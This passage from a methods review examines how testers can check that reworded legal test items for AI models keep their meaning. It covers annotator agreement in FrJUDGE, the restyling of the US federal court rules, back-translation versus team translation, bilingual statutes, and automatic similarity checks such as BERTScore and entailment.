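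The instructions are also unclear about how to treat the researchers' own example of a legal difference, between "automobile" and "vehicle". A simplification that replaces "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout is consistent, so it does not contain a consistency error. It might still count as a confusion, but each student had to decide that individually.

### Measuring their agreement

Two students gave the same simplification the same score only 26% of the time. Some of those matches would have occurred by chance, so Beauchemin and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled all their scores at random:

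α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected after shuffling. Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often. The students' scores differed 74% of the time, and their alpha was 0.10, which implies that shuffled scores would have differed about 83% of the time. The students therefore matched about 26% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

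This version of alpha counts the difference between a 9 and a 10 as equal to the difference between a 1 and a 10. That makes sense for unordered categories but not for a ten-point scale. Suppose one rater scores four texts 10, 8, 4 and 2, and another scores them 9, 7, 3 and 1. The raters rank the texts identically and differ by only one point on each, but their alpha is 0 because no two scores match. The ordinal version of alpha weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores in rank order, which raises their alpha to 0.92.

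Baral rebuilt FrJUDGE from the raw ratings because the public release does not identify which student gave which score. The ordinal alpha was 0.325, three times the published figure but still low. Srikanth and colleagues' reviewers reached 0.81 on a similar measure, though they had the easier task of marking everyday sentences valid or invalid.

### Why the students disagreed

Baral found that the students formed two stable groups. Three students' scores averaged 7.61, and the other two students' averaged 4.34. On 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Two students who chose neighbouring brackets and found the same number of errors would differ by only four points. So in most of these cases, a student must have called the text off-track or found at least two more errors than another student.

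The students agreed better on which texts were worse than on how bad they were. The correlation between one student's scores and the mean of the other four was 0.597 on average. If ρ is the typical correlation between two students, one student's correlation with the mean of k others is

ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 4, a result of 0.597 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.46. If one rater is generally stricter than another, that lowers alpha but doesn't affect the correlation.

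Baral's figures also give a rough estimate of the sources of disagreement. The five-student averages have a standard deviation of 2.40 across the texts. If the students varied their scores about equally, each student's scores had a variance of about 10.1. Of that, 4.7 reflects differences between texts that the students saw alike, and 5.4 reflects individual opinions of particular texts. Differences in strictness between students add about 3.2. On this estimate, 35% of the total variation comes from the texts, 24% from the students' strictness and 41% from disagreement over particular texts.

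The instructions are a plausible cause of the differences in severity. The two groups' averages are 3.27 points apart, close to the four-point gap between the starting scores of the top two brackets. A student who usually starts one bracket lower than her colleagues would produce a difference of about this size even if she found the same errors.

Missing context could explain some of the disagreement over particular texts. In one of the researchers' examples, the original clause deletes an exclusion "under the following conditions", and GPT-4 Turbo's version deletes it "under certain conditions". The conditions appear elsewhere in the form. A student who assumes the conditions will still follow the simplified clause may see no change in meaning, while one who reads the clause alone may think the policyholder can no longer tell which conditions apply. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that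 the stricter students may have drawn on their knowledge of the likely context and case law.

The researchers do not see the low agreement as a problem, because they think legal meaning is open to interpretation and lawyers will differ on it. Such differences probably explain some of the disagreement. But if they explained all of it, the students should have divided differently from clause to clause, and the same two would not have been so much stricter overall. The students also sorted isolated clauses into the 18 legal types fairly consistently, with an alpha of 0.55.

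The 41% therefore includes legal disagreement, guesses about context, and simple mistakes. A tester could separate these by having each reviewer score some pairs twice to catch mistakes, and by showing the full contract for some pairs to see the effect of context.

### What an average hides

The final FrJUDGE score for each text is the mean of the five ratings. Baral estimates its reliability at 0.81, meaning that averages from another five similar students should correlate with these at about 0.81. But a stable average can conceal a serious objection. Scores of 10, 10, 10, 1 and 1 and scores of 7, 7, 6, 6 and 6 both have a mean of 6.4, but in the first case two reviewers think the rewording badly misstates the law and three see nothing wrong. A tester needs to know why the two objected, because if they noticed a missing exception that the others overlooked, the rewording is faulty despite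 the three high scores. The average is also the target for automatic scores, which vary widely in how closely they match it.

A perfect score of 10 means only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved". The researchers chose this definition because most of the students were reluctant to call any two texts equivalent, and because they themselves worried about the legal risk of declaring a meaning perfectly preserved. A tester can expect similar caution from lawyers asked whether two wordings are equivalent, so it is more useful to ask them to identify any difference and say whether it matters.

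Beauchemin and colleagues concede that the only complete test of a rewording would be to argue it before a tribunal. Few rewordings ever reach a tribunal, but legislatures and courts sometimes reword binding law without meaning to change it, and lawyers then argue over the new wording.

### Rewording the federal court rules

The US federal courts have five sets of procedural rules. Their rule-making committees began a project in 1991 to rewrite all five in plainer English without changing their substance. The new Civil Rules took effect in 2007 and the Rules of Evidence in 2011, and the last set, on bankruptcy, followed in 2024. Joseph Kimble, a law professor, joined as a style consultant in 2000. In a memo that introduced the draft Civil Rules, Kimble (2005), in *Guiding Principles for Restyling the Civil Rules*, described how the committees reviewed each one:

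1. The style consultants wrote a first draft.
2. The committee's reporter, a law professor who advises it, and another expert on civil procedure wrote memos on possible changes in meaning.
3. The consultants revised the draft in response.
4. A style subcommittee reviewed the whole draft and passed on any questions it could not resolve.
5. Two subcommittees reviewed half the rules each, and rejected any wording that a "significant minority" thought would change the substance.
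6. The full advisory committee considered the remaining questions.
7. The Standing Committee, which oversees all five sets of rules, reviewed the result.

The public then had ten months to comment. Kimble (2025) looks back on the five projects in *Redrafting All the Federal Court Rules* and recalls that the memos on Civil Rules 1 to 7 alone ran to 30 or 40 pages each. The procedural experts who checked for changes in meaning had not written the new wording, and he credits them with catching "any number of questionable changes" in the consultants' drafts.

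If everyone agreed that a change was purely stylistic, the committees used the style consultants' version, even if members disliked it. But if even a small minority thought it was substantive, the minority usually prevailed. FrJUDGE's students often split three to two. A majority vote would let the lenient three approve a text, and an average would let them outweigh the other two. Under the committees' rule, the strict two could usually have blocked it.

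The committees also refused to change some wording because it was so familiar to lawyers. They called these "sacred phrases." Examples include "failure to state a claim upon which relief can be granted" in the Civil Rules and "subsequent remedial measures" in the Rules of Evidence. Kimble thought that some of them could easily have been improved without changing their meaning, while others were risky to change. The committees kept them all, so they didn't have to decide which were safe to change.

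The committee treated difficult ambiguities the same way. The old Civil Rules sometimes required "cause" and sometimes "good cause", and the committee had to work out whether anyone had intended a difference. It chose one term if it could establish that nobody had, and otherwise kept both. Civil Rule 59 allowed a new trial for any reason for which courts had "heretofore" granted one. After research and long discussion, the committee still could not tell whether this meant before the rule was adopted or before it was applied, so it kept "heretofore".

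Gensler (2010), who sat on the Civil Rules committee from 2005, reports in *Must, Should, Shall* that a small number of changes the committee recognised as substantive went ahead on a separate track from the style changes. Otherwise, the committee rejected any wording that it thought posed a serious risk of changing the meaning.

Kimble considers all five projects a success because only a small number of the thousands of provisions have since needed adjustment. He helped write them, and he gives no exact count. The number of later corrections is also a poor measure of how often the meaning changed, because a correction requires someone to notice the change, object to it and persuade a committee to act. Judges who know that the drafters intended no change may keep applying the old meaning, so the error stays in the text and nobody has a reason to correct it.

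### How "shall" became "should"

The best-documented fault is in the rewording of Rule 56, which covers judgment without a trial. From 1938 the rule had directed that summary judgment "shall be rendered" if there was no genuine issue of material fact and the law entitled the party asking for judgment to win. The style guidelines barred "shall" because drafters had used it in too many senses. The Civil Rules contained almost 500 instances of the word. Gensler recounts that the committee changed 375 to "must" and removed the others by shortening the sentence, using the present tense or choosing another verb.

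In Rule 56, the committee rejected "must" as too rigid because the Supreme Court had indicated that a judge could sometimes refuse summary judgment even when a party met the requirements. It rejected "may" as too weak because the Court had treated summary judgment as an integral part of federal procedure in *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* (1986), and the opinion's language could even be read as making summary judgment mandatory. "Should" seemed to fall between the two. The committee explained in a note to the 2007 rule that courts would "seldom exercise the discretion to deny" summary judgment when there was no genuine issue of material fact.

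This was a deliberate decision by people who knew the word was difficult, and it passed every later stage of review. A group of eleven law professors and ten practising lawyers examined the whole set of restyled rules, and fifteen other groups or individuals sent written comments. Only one of those comments, from the law professor Bradley Scott Shannon, directly addressed the change to "should".

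In 2008 the committee proposed other amendments to Rule 56 and asked whether "should" was the right word. By Gensler's count, 48 written comments and 25 witnesses addressed the question. Defence lawyers, who had organised a campaign, generally wanted "must", and plaintiffs' lawyers generally wanted to keep the judge's discretion. The readers in 2005 could have made the same arguments, but by 2008 the committee had asked them directly, and many also had a stake in the outcome.

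The committee restored "shall" instead of choosing either word. Earlier decisions conflicted on how much discretion "shall" allowed, so any clearer verb would have favoured one side. The committee decided that "shall" had always been part of a sacred phrase. It acted because "should" might influence judges, and did not have to show that any judge had decided a case differently. Brunet, who testified during the revision, wrote that "should" "clearly adds a layer of discretion".

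The committee confirmed this sequence in its note to the 2010 amendment, reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 56*, and explained that "shall" had "acquired significance over many decades of use". Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* gives the restored wording, "The court shall grant summary judgment".

The 2010 rule also replaced the 2007 rule's "genuine issue" with "genuine dispute", although the older wording had been on the list of sacred phrases. In a report published by U.S. Courts, the committee had described its proposal as revising the procedure without changing the standard for granting summary judgment. It therefore did not intend to change the standard when it replaced a word in one protected phrase and restored a word in another. A tester can use a list of protected phrases as a precaution, but cannot infer from it that every change to those phrases is faulty or that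 every other change is safe.

### The case against restyling

The project's critics included legal academics such as Edward Hartnett, who published *Against (Mere) Restyling* in 2006. Edward Cooper, the Civil Rules committee's reporter, had already set out the general objections in *Restyling the Civil Rules* (2004) to answer them. He says almost all practising lawyers raised the most basic one, that a rule cannot become clearer and keep exactly the same meaning, because if the old wording was unclear, some cases will come out differently under the new wording.

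Cooper accepted much of this. He wrote that no two words are exact synonyms and that even a new layout can settle a question the old one left open. The old Rule 5 ended a long list of documents with the words "and similar paper". Once the drafters had divided the list into paragraphs, those words clearly applied only to the last group of documents. Cooper thought this was the right reading but admitted that it was a choice. The old Rule 8 required a denial to "meet" the substance of an allegation, and a draft changed this to "respond to". "Meet" suggests a more direct confrontation, and Cooper worried that "respond to" might gradually weaken the requirement.

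Lawyers also have a motive to find differences. Cooper expected some to argue for new meanings they knew the drafters had not intended, because doing so would help their clients.

He replied that changes in meaning were "no reason to surrender the project." The meaning of the rules would change anyway, he argued, as judges applied them to new circumstances. Courts had often read the old rules to mean what they ought to mean, and would do the same with the new ones. He considered an occasional unintended change acceptable if the restyled rules were easier to use.

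This may be a good defence of restyling, since the rule-makers could weigh a few changes in meaning against clearer rules for everyone. It does not help someone testing an AI system for consistency, who gets no such benefit from a rewording.

The drafters also used a standard of equivalence that can mislead in a test. Cooper wrote that a restyled rule could state what the old one had come to mean in practice, even if the old text suggested otherwise. Under one provision, a written question to the other side was "not necessarily objectionable" merely because it asked for an opinion about the facts. Lawyers ignored "necessarily", so the drafters proposed to delete it. A lawyer who knows the practice would treat the two versions alike. But if a test item tells the model to rely on the supplied text alone, only the original leaves room for an objection.

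### A review form

The two bodies of evidence suggest asking reviewers specific questions rather than asking for a ten-point rating or general comments. At least two reviewers who did not write the rewording should examine each pair separately, with access to the complete test item. The tester should specify the jurisdiction and date, and whether to judge the text alone or together with case law. Each reviewer then answers these questions in writing.

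| Question | Possible replies |
|---|---|
| For each element that has to stay fixed in this kind of text, is it the same in both versions? | Same, different or cannot tell, separately for each element |
| Which answers would you accept to the first version? Which would you accept to the second? | Two lists, written before comparing them |
| Would the correct answer change? | Yes, no or cannot tell |
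| If the item's facts were different, could the correct answer change? | No, or a short example |
| Does either version settle a point that the other leaves open? | No, or the words responsible |
| What would you do with the rewording? | Keep, repair or reject, with a reason |

FrJUDGE's students were reluctant to say that two texts were equivalent, so the form does not include that question. Separate questions also reduce the effect of how strict a reviewer is in general, because she has to name a difference rather than choose a bracket. They direct her attention to individual words, as the committee did when it asked about "should". The "Cannot tell" option distinguishes missing context from a change in meaning. If several reviewers choose it, the tester should supply more of the document and ask again.

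One of the restyled Rules of Evidence shows how the replies can differ within a single pair. Rule 609(d) covers juvenile adjudications, which are findings that a minor committed an offence. Under the old rule, a court "may" allow such evidence against a witness in a criminal case if certain conditions are met. Under the new rule, the evidence "is admissible under this rule only if" they are met. Kimble presents the new version as an example of better layout, and the conditions look much the same. However, the new version drops the word "may", which expressly gave the judge a choice. The judge may still have that choice, because "only if" makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient.

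If a test item asks whether a judge can admit a juvenile adjudication in a civil case, the correct answer is no under either version of Rule 609(d). If it asks whether a judge must admit the evidence once all the conditions are met, the answer under the old version seems to be no, but a careful reader of the new version might answer "cannot tell". The same rewording therefore keeps the answer to the first item but may change the answer to the second.

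The tester also has to decide how many objections are enough to reject a rewording. Suppose 10% of rewordings are faulty, and each reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones but also objects to 10% of the sound ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Decision rule | Faulty rewordings rejected | Sound rewordings rejected | Faulty share of those kept |
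|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% | 4.7% |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 84% | 19% | 2.1% |
| Five reviewers, majority decides | 68% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Five reviewers, any one can reject | 99% | 41% | 0.2% |

Two reviewers who can each reject a rewording leave fewer faults than a majority vote of five, at less than half the cost. But they also discard almost a fifth of the sound rewordings, and these may be the substantial rewrites that test a model hardest. Real reviewers are less independent than assumed in the table, since they share training and may overlook the same faults, so adding more of them will help less than the table predicts. The tester can estimate her reviewers' error rates by mixing in some pairs she knows are faulty and some that differ only in a minor detail, such as a street address.

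Experts' time limits how many reworded questions they can review. Beauchemin and colleagues had an annotation budget of $5,000, and each student needed up to 30 hours for 297 short pairs. The form would take longer per pair, so for a large test, the tester can reserve it for a random sample and for any reworded instruction used for many items.

When reviewers disagree, they should read each other's reasons and answer again. One may have noticed an exception that the other missed, which would settle the disagreement. If they still disagree, the tester should keep both sets of replies and mark the pair as contested, without averaging the replies or deleting the pair. She can then report separately how often the model changes its answer on accepted and contested pairs. Suppose it does so on 5% of 900 accepted pairs and 40% of 100 contested ones. The overall rate is 8.5%, but 4 of those percentage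 points come from pairs on which the experts could not agree.

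## Back-translation and parallel legal texts

Survey researchers often cannot read the languages their questionnaires are translated into. To check a translation, they ask a second person to translate it back into English, then compare the two English texts. AI researchers use back-translation to produce rewordings. A program translates an English question into another language and back, and the researchers keep the result.

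Survey researchers keep the foreign text and use the returned English only to check it, whereas AI researchers keep the returned English and discard the foreign text. A mistake in the French that disappears in the translation back into English therefore harms the questionnaire but not the rewording.

### The two procedures

The check owes much of its popularity to Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, who tested it with 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam. They spoke ten languages besides English. He recommended roughly these steps:

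1. Write an English text that is easy to translate, with simple sentences and repeated nouns instead of pronouns.
2. Have one bilingual person translate it.
3. Have another translate the result back without seeing the original.
4. Ask raters to list any differences between the versions that would change what a reader understands.
5. Correct the translation, or the English original, and repeat until the raters find no such errors.
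6. Try the translation on people who speak the language, then give the different versions to comparable groups of bilinguals and compare their answers.

In the shorter machine method, software translates the test item into a second language, called the pivot, and back again. The tester can use several pivots to get more variety. She then discards exact copies and, in many designs, results with low similarity scores.

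The choice of pivot language affects which faults are likely. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, point out that Turkish does not distinguish "he" from "she". If a fact pattern reads "Mr Reed gave Ms Cole the keys after she signed the lease", the Turkish version loses the pronoun's gender. The translation back into English may then use "he", which would make Mr Reed the person who signed the lease.

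### One provision, out and back

An invented insurance provision reads, "The owner of an automobile shall send the insurer written notice and proof of any theft within 30 days." A translator might put it into French as "Le propriétaire d'une voiture envoie à l'assureur un avis écrit et une preuve de tout vol dans les 30 jours." A second translator might translate the French back into English as "The owner of a car sends the insurer written notice and proof of any theft within 30 days."

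| Element | English | French | Returned English | What can shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | shall send | envoie | sends | A duty now reads like a description of what owners do. |
| Defined term | automobile | voiture | car | Motorcycles and trucks may drop out, and the statute's definition no longer attaches to the word. |
| Scope | written notice and proof | un avis écrit et une preuve | written notice and proof | The English is ambiguous about whether the proof must be in writing. The French requires only the notice to be. |

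The returned sentence differs from the original in two places, and either change could alter an answer, so it is a poor rewording. It is also a misleading check on the French. Comparing it with the original makes "envoie" look like an error, though the word is correct, and doesn't reveal the change in scope, because the English phrase came back unchanged.

"Envoie" is correct because French statutes commonly impose duties in the present tense. In section 11 of Canada's federal Interpretation Act, the English version defines "shall" as imperative, while the French version gives the present indicative as the main way to express an obligation. A back-translator who knows the convention would have written "shall send".

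### What a match and a mismatch show

Brislin himself claimed only that two identical English versions "suggest" an equivalent translation, and he gave reasons why they might not.

A skilled back-translator can unknowingly correct a mistranslation. Suppose the French text had wrongly used "peut envoyer" ("may send"). A translator familiar with insurance law would expect a duty there and might write "shall send."

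Two errors can also cancel out. The German for "must not" is "darf nicht", but a careless translator may write "muss nicht", which looks more like the English but means "need not". "The tenant must not repaint the walls" then becomes a German sentence meaning that the tenant does not have to repaint them. If the back-translator makes the same mistake in reverse, the back-translation matches the original English word for word, although the German has lost the prohibition.

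A literal translation is especially likely to match the source when translated back, because it keeps the source's vocabulary and grammar. In English contract law, a promise usually needs "consideration", meaning something given in exchange. If a translator rendered this in French as "considération", it would translate back to "consideration", but French readers would take it to mean esteem or careful thought.

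In Brislin's study, errors in the back-translation were only a rough guide to errors in the translation. Raters compared the original English with the back-translation, and bilingual raters compared the original with the translation itself. The correlation between the two error counts was 0.58, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The errors found by comparing the English versions had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how well bilingual readers answered questions about the translation, though Brislin thought the questions might have been too easy to separate good translations from bad.

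A mismatch is also weak evidence of a bad translation, because the back-translator may have introduced the error. Bilingual raters found the fewest errors in one set of translations into Palauan, but its back-translation was very poor. Brislin concluded that the second translator had translated a good text badly. The raters also disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them read the same pairs of English texts, the errors they both found made up only 51% to 64% of those listed by the rater who found more.

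To illustrate how these problems combine with invented numbers, suppose 10% of translated items are faulty, back-translation reveals 70% of the faults, and 20% of the sound items also come back looking wrong. Of every 1,000 items, 750 will match the original, and 30 of those (4%) will be faulty. The other 250 will not match, but 180 of them (72%) will be sound, so a tester who rejects every mismatch will discard far more good translations than bad ones. The mismatches are still worth reading because they contain 70 of the 100 faulty items.

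Brislin put more weight on whether people respond to both versions the same way. After three rounds of translation and revision, he gave a 33-item personality questionnaire to 80 bilingual students. On average, the 20 who read it in English answered "true" to 14.45 items, and the 20 who read it in Chamorro answered "true" to 14.20. The close averages are encouraging, but with groups this small and scores this varied, the true difference could still be about three items in either direction.

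### Team translation

Large cross-national surveys have since moved to a method called TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Dorer (2022), in *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines*, sets out how the European Social Survey uses it:

- **Translation:** at least two translators work from the English into their mother tongue. Ideally, each translates the whole questionnaire independently.
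- **Review:** the translators meet a reviewer who knows both translation and questionnaire design. They go through every question and agree on a version.
- **Adjudication:** someone who knows the subject, the survey and both languages settles whatever they could not.
- **Pretesting:** the team tries the questionnaire on respondents and revises it if necessary.
- **Documentation:** the team records its problems and decisions throughout.

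*The TRAPD method for survey translation*, from the European Values Study, describes the same five phases for the study's 2017 questionnaire. Dorer argues that the approach gives better results than back-translation at no greater cost, and Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend back-translation, though it remains common in health research. Their reasons are largely practical: translators who work alone have blind spots, and a second draft gives the group an alternative to discuss.

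For the insurance provision, one translator might write "un avis écrit et une preuve", and another "un avis et une preuve écrits", which requires both documents to be in writing. Anyone comparing the drafts would see the ambiguity in the English, which did not show up in the back-translation. The same method works within one language. If two lawyers independently reword a clause and only one adds a condition, a reviewer knows to check that point against the original.

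A review meeting can still approve wording that readers won't understand. Mohler and colleagues describe a case in which "herbal remedies" was translated as "phytotherapie". An independent assessor marked the translation correct, but most respondents probably would not have understood it. TRAPD includes a pretest to catch such problems.

The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), from the International Test Commission, contain 18 guidelines that cover the process from permissions to documentation. Under these guidelines, developers should choose experts who know the languages, cultures and subject, show that instructions and items have a similar meaning for every intended group, run a pilot, and provide statistical evidence that the versions measure the same thing. A back-translation can contribute to this evidence but cannot replace data from test takers.

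### Legal terms with no counterpart

Even an excellent team may find no right word for a legal term, because the term refers to an institution that another legal system may not have. The word "trust", for example, refers to different institutions within Canada. In the common-law provinces, a trustee holds legal title to the property, and the beneficiary of a simple trust has an equitable interest in it, which is a form of property right. Quebec's civil-law "fiducie" is also called a trust in English texts, but under article 1261 of the Civil Code of Québec, the property forms a separate fund in which neither the trustee nor the beneficiary has any property right.

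"Trust" is translated into French as "fiducie" and back into English as "trust", so the wording matches perfectly even though the two terms refer to different legal institutions. If a test item asks whether the beneficiary has a property right in a house that forms part of a trust, the answer may be yes in Ontario and no in Quebec. An English rewording made through French would not be affected if the item names the province. But a French version of the test could lead readers to apply Quebec law, which would change the question.

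When two languages lack equivalent concepts, Mohler and colleagues advise translators to use the best approximation and record the difference. Canada's Parliament has gone further by legislating for terms that have different meanings in civil law and common law. Under section 8.2 of the Interpretation Act, when a federal statute uses such a term, the civil-law meaning normally applies in Quebec and the common-law meaning elsewhere.

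### When both versions are the law

Multilingual legislation is a natural test of how well experts can write the same rule twice. Canada's federal statutes have equal authority in English and French, so neither version overrides the other. Drafters have written the two versions side by side since the late 1970s, and they have strong reasons to make the meanings match.

They did not always succeed. In *R. v. Daoust* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of two men who ran a second-hand shop in Quebec City and had bought goods that an undercover police officer presented as stolen. The prosecution charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime. The English version of the offence listed acts such as using or transferring property and ended with the phrase "otherwise deals with", which could cover buying. The French version had a similar list but no equivalent of that phrase.

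The Court applied a two-step rule. A judge first looks for the meaning the versions share. If one version is ambiguous and the other is plain, the shared meaning is the plain one, and if one version is broader than the other, the shared meaning is normally the narrower one. The judge then checks that this meaning fits what Parliament intended. The Court adopted the narrower French version, under which buying the goods was not laundering, and upheld the men's acquittals.

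EU legislation is equally authentic in 24 languages, so 276 pairs of versions could conflict. The leading early case, *Stauder v. City of Ulm* (1969), was decided when there were four languages. The European Commission had let member states sell cheap butter to people on welfare. Two versions of its decision, including the German, required a coupon bearing the buyer's name, while the other two required only a coupon that referred to the person concerned. Erich Stauder objected to giving his name to shopkeepers.

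The European Court of Justice held that nobody could read one language version of the decision in isolation. A court had to look for its author's real intention and its aim in the light of all four versions. The European Court chose the most liberal reading that would still achieve that aim, so Stauder did not have to reveal his name. In *Regina v. Bouchereau* (1977), it held more generally that when versions diverge, a court must interpret the provision by its purpose and the general scheme of the rules it belongs to.

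Such cases show that two texts can differ in wording and still have the same legal meaning, but not how often versions conflict, because people litigate only the differences that might help them. A competent reader could accept that a buyer was guilty from the English text of the Canadian offence alone, but probably not from the French alone. Once *Daoust* applies, the answer is the same for both. A tester who uses official versions as ready-made equivalents must therefore decide whether the model should rely on the supplied text or on the law as courts have interpreted it.

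### Round trips in tests of language models

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used round-trip translation to reword general-knowledge questions. Zolfaghari trained two variants of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones, then used simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the variants by their internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but between 0.52 and 0.58 on 106 questions reworded by round-trip translation. Rewording by word substitution or by changing sentence structure gave similar results.

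Zolfaghari attributes the drop to the probes' dependence on surface phrasing and treats the rewordings as equivalent in meaning, but the description of how they were produced doesn't include a check that they were equivalent. Phrasing may not be the whole explanation, because the same probes scored 0.91 or higher on questions from a different exam, whose wording had even less in common with the originals. Something else about how the reworded questions were prepared may have contributed.

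The experiment did not involve law, and it measured internal activity rather than changed answers, so it gives no rate of inconsistency. The legal studies described so far used variants written by hand or directly by a language model. A tester who back-translates legal items can reduce the risk of changing their meaning by translating only the instruction and leaving the statute, the facts and the disputed word unchanged. She can then compare the returned English with the original without knowing the pivot language.

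## Automatic checks of preserved meaning

Researchers who generate rewordings by machine often check them automatically, because a program can score thousands of pairs in the several minutes a lawyer may need to compare one rewording with its original. Common checks include counting shared words, comparing numerical representations of the two texts, testing whether each text follows from the other, and asking a language model whether the two mean the same thing.

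### How the checks work

Token Jaccard, a standard measure of word overlap, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "The insurer must defend the insured" and "The insurer may defend the insured" share four of six distinct words, so their overlap is 0.67. The same swap is harder to detect in a longer sentence. If the sentence has 28 distinct words, the overlap is 27/29, or 0.93.

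Word overlap gives no credit for synonyms, which similarity scores try to recognise. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts about similar things. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore applies the same idea to individual words. A model gives each word an embedding that depends on its context. The program then pairs each word with its closest match in the other text. Precision is the average match over the rewording's words, and recall is the average over the original's words. The usual score combines them. If 29 words in a sentence of 30 match perfectly and "must" matches "may" at 0.7, the average is still 0.99.

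An entailment check uses a classifier to estimate how likely one text is to follow from another. "The landlord must give the tenant written notice" implies "The tenant must receive written notice", but the second sentence does not imply the first, because it does not say who gives the notice. A tester therefore runs the check in both directions and takes the lower score. The rewording has probably left something out if it does not imply the original, or added something if the original does not imply it. A missing exception usually counts as an addition. For example, if "Dogs may not enter, except guide dogs" becomes "Dogs may not enter", the rewording adds a ban on guide dogs.

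A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that the tester asks to rate a pair of questions or answer yes or no. The tester can tell it which details matter, but its verdict depends partly on the wording of the request.

### A typical acceptance rule

Testers usually accept any rewording whose similarity score is above a fixed threshold. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) relied partly on this rule in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which tested whether language models that grade other models' answers give different grades when the grading instructions are reworded. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each instruction. The similarity scores averaged 0.93, well above the 0.80 threshold that the researchers call commonly used, while word overlap averaged only 0.38. Three language models also rated how similar the original and reworded instructions were, giving average ratings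 between 79% and 84%.

The researchers also had three human annotators rate whether the instructions in each pair required the same evaluation task. The ratings averaged 76 out of 100, and the annotators largely agreed (kappa = 0.78). But the average is hard to interpret, because it could mean that they had slight doubts about every pair or that they rejected about a quarter of the pairs outright.

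One of the published pairs may not keep its meaning. The first instruction is to judge whether a response is "understandable", and the second is to judge whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but intelligible response could meet the first standard but not the second. The researchers suggest that the longer phrase may subtly raise the standard.

When Subasic and colleagues repeated the instructions word for word, the models' grades had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.89. Across rewordings, kappa fell to 0.24 in their headline figure, or an average of 0.40 in their breakdown by task. The similarity score did not predict which pairs of instructions would produce matching grades (r = −0.11, p = 0.157). They conclude that the models react to surface features. However, the similarity scores ranged only from 0.92 to 0.95, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The score would also fail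 to predict agreement if some rewordings changed the meaning and the score missed those changes.

Their best evidence of equivalence comes from ten annotators who graded answers under the reworded instructions and reached a kappa of 0.80. This suggests that most of the rewordings cannot have changed the task very much for human readers.

### Reversing the law with one edit

Beauchemin and colleagues proposed two minimum tests for any automatic measure of legal meaning. A sentence compared with itself should score at least 99%, and two unrelated sentences should score at most 1%. Baral objects that a measure of word overlap could pass both tests without measuring meaning, because unrelated sentences differ in their words as well as their meaning. Baral's LexFlip data set separates wording from meaning by changing the legal meaning while keeping nearly all the words.

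The sentences come from the French versions of two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code. Baral made one small edit to each sentence and removed any edited sentence that a grammar check flagged, so that a program could not detect the edits by looking for bad French. This left 373 pairs with an average word overlap of 0.93 and none below 0.75. Of these, 310 belong to six main families of edit, which change modality, party, polarity, amount, scope or time. The other 63 change a connective or a class of things, and Baral reports them separately because their legal effect is less certain.

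Each check then produces three scores for a sentence s: one against itself, one against its edited version s′, and one against an unrelated sentence u from the same statutes. If m is the score, the margin is

margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

The margin is 0 if the edit did not affect the score and 1 if it lowered the score as much as substituting an unrelated sentence would. For BERTScore with a French language model, the margin is (1.000 − 0.982)/(1.000 − 0.193) = 0.022. For two-way entailment, it is (0.784 − 0.265)/(0.784 − 0.010) = 0.670.

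| Check | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Entailment, edited version to original only | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
| Entailment, original to edited version only | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
| Prompted judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Word overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Sentence embedding with the highest margin | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
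| BERTScore with the lowest margin | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

The seven embedding and BERTScore measures had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, smaller than the margin for a simple count of shared words. A recall-only version of BERTScore, which should respond more to omissions, had a margin of only 0.023.

Checking entailment in both directions worked much better than checking it in one, probably because a duty implies a permission. An insurer that must defend the insured also may defend the insured, so changing "must" to "may" breaks entailment in only one direction.

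The entailment classifier would fail the first of Beauchemin and colleagues' minimum tests. The average probability it gave that a sentence follows from itself was 78.0%, and it gave a probability of at least 99% for only 1.3% of the sentences. Baral therefore recommends reporting the result of that test but not using it to exclude a measure.

The next table gives the margin for the most common edits, averaged over all 13 measures in the comparison.

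| What changes | Edit | Pairs | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Delete "ne ... pas" (not) | 21 | 0.333 |
| Time | Swap "avant" (before) and "après" (after) | 9 | 0.272 |
| Amount | Multiply by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| Modality | Change "doit" (must) to "peut" (may) | 82 | 0.241 |
| Modality | Change "peut" (may) to "doit" (must) | 111 | 0.167 |
| Scope | Change "tous les" (all) to "certains" (some) | 42 | 0.153 |
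| Connective (outside the six families) | Swap "et" (and) and "ou" (or) | 53 | 0.069 |
| Party | Swap "assureur" (insurer) and "assuré" (insured) | 14 | 0.035 |

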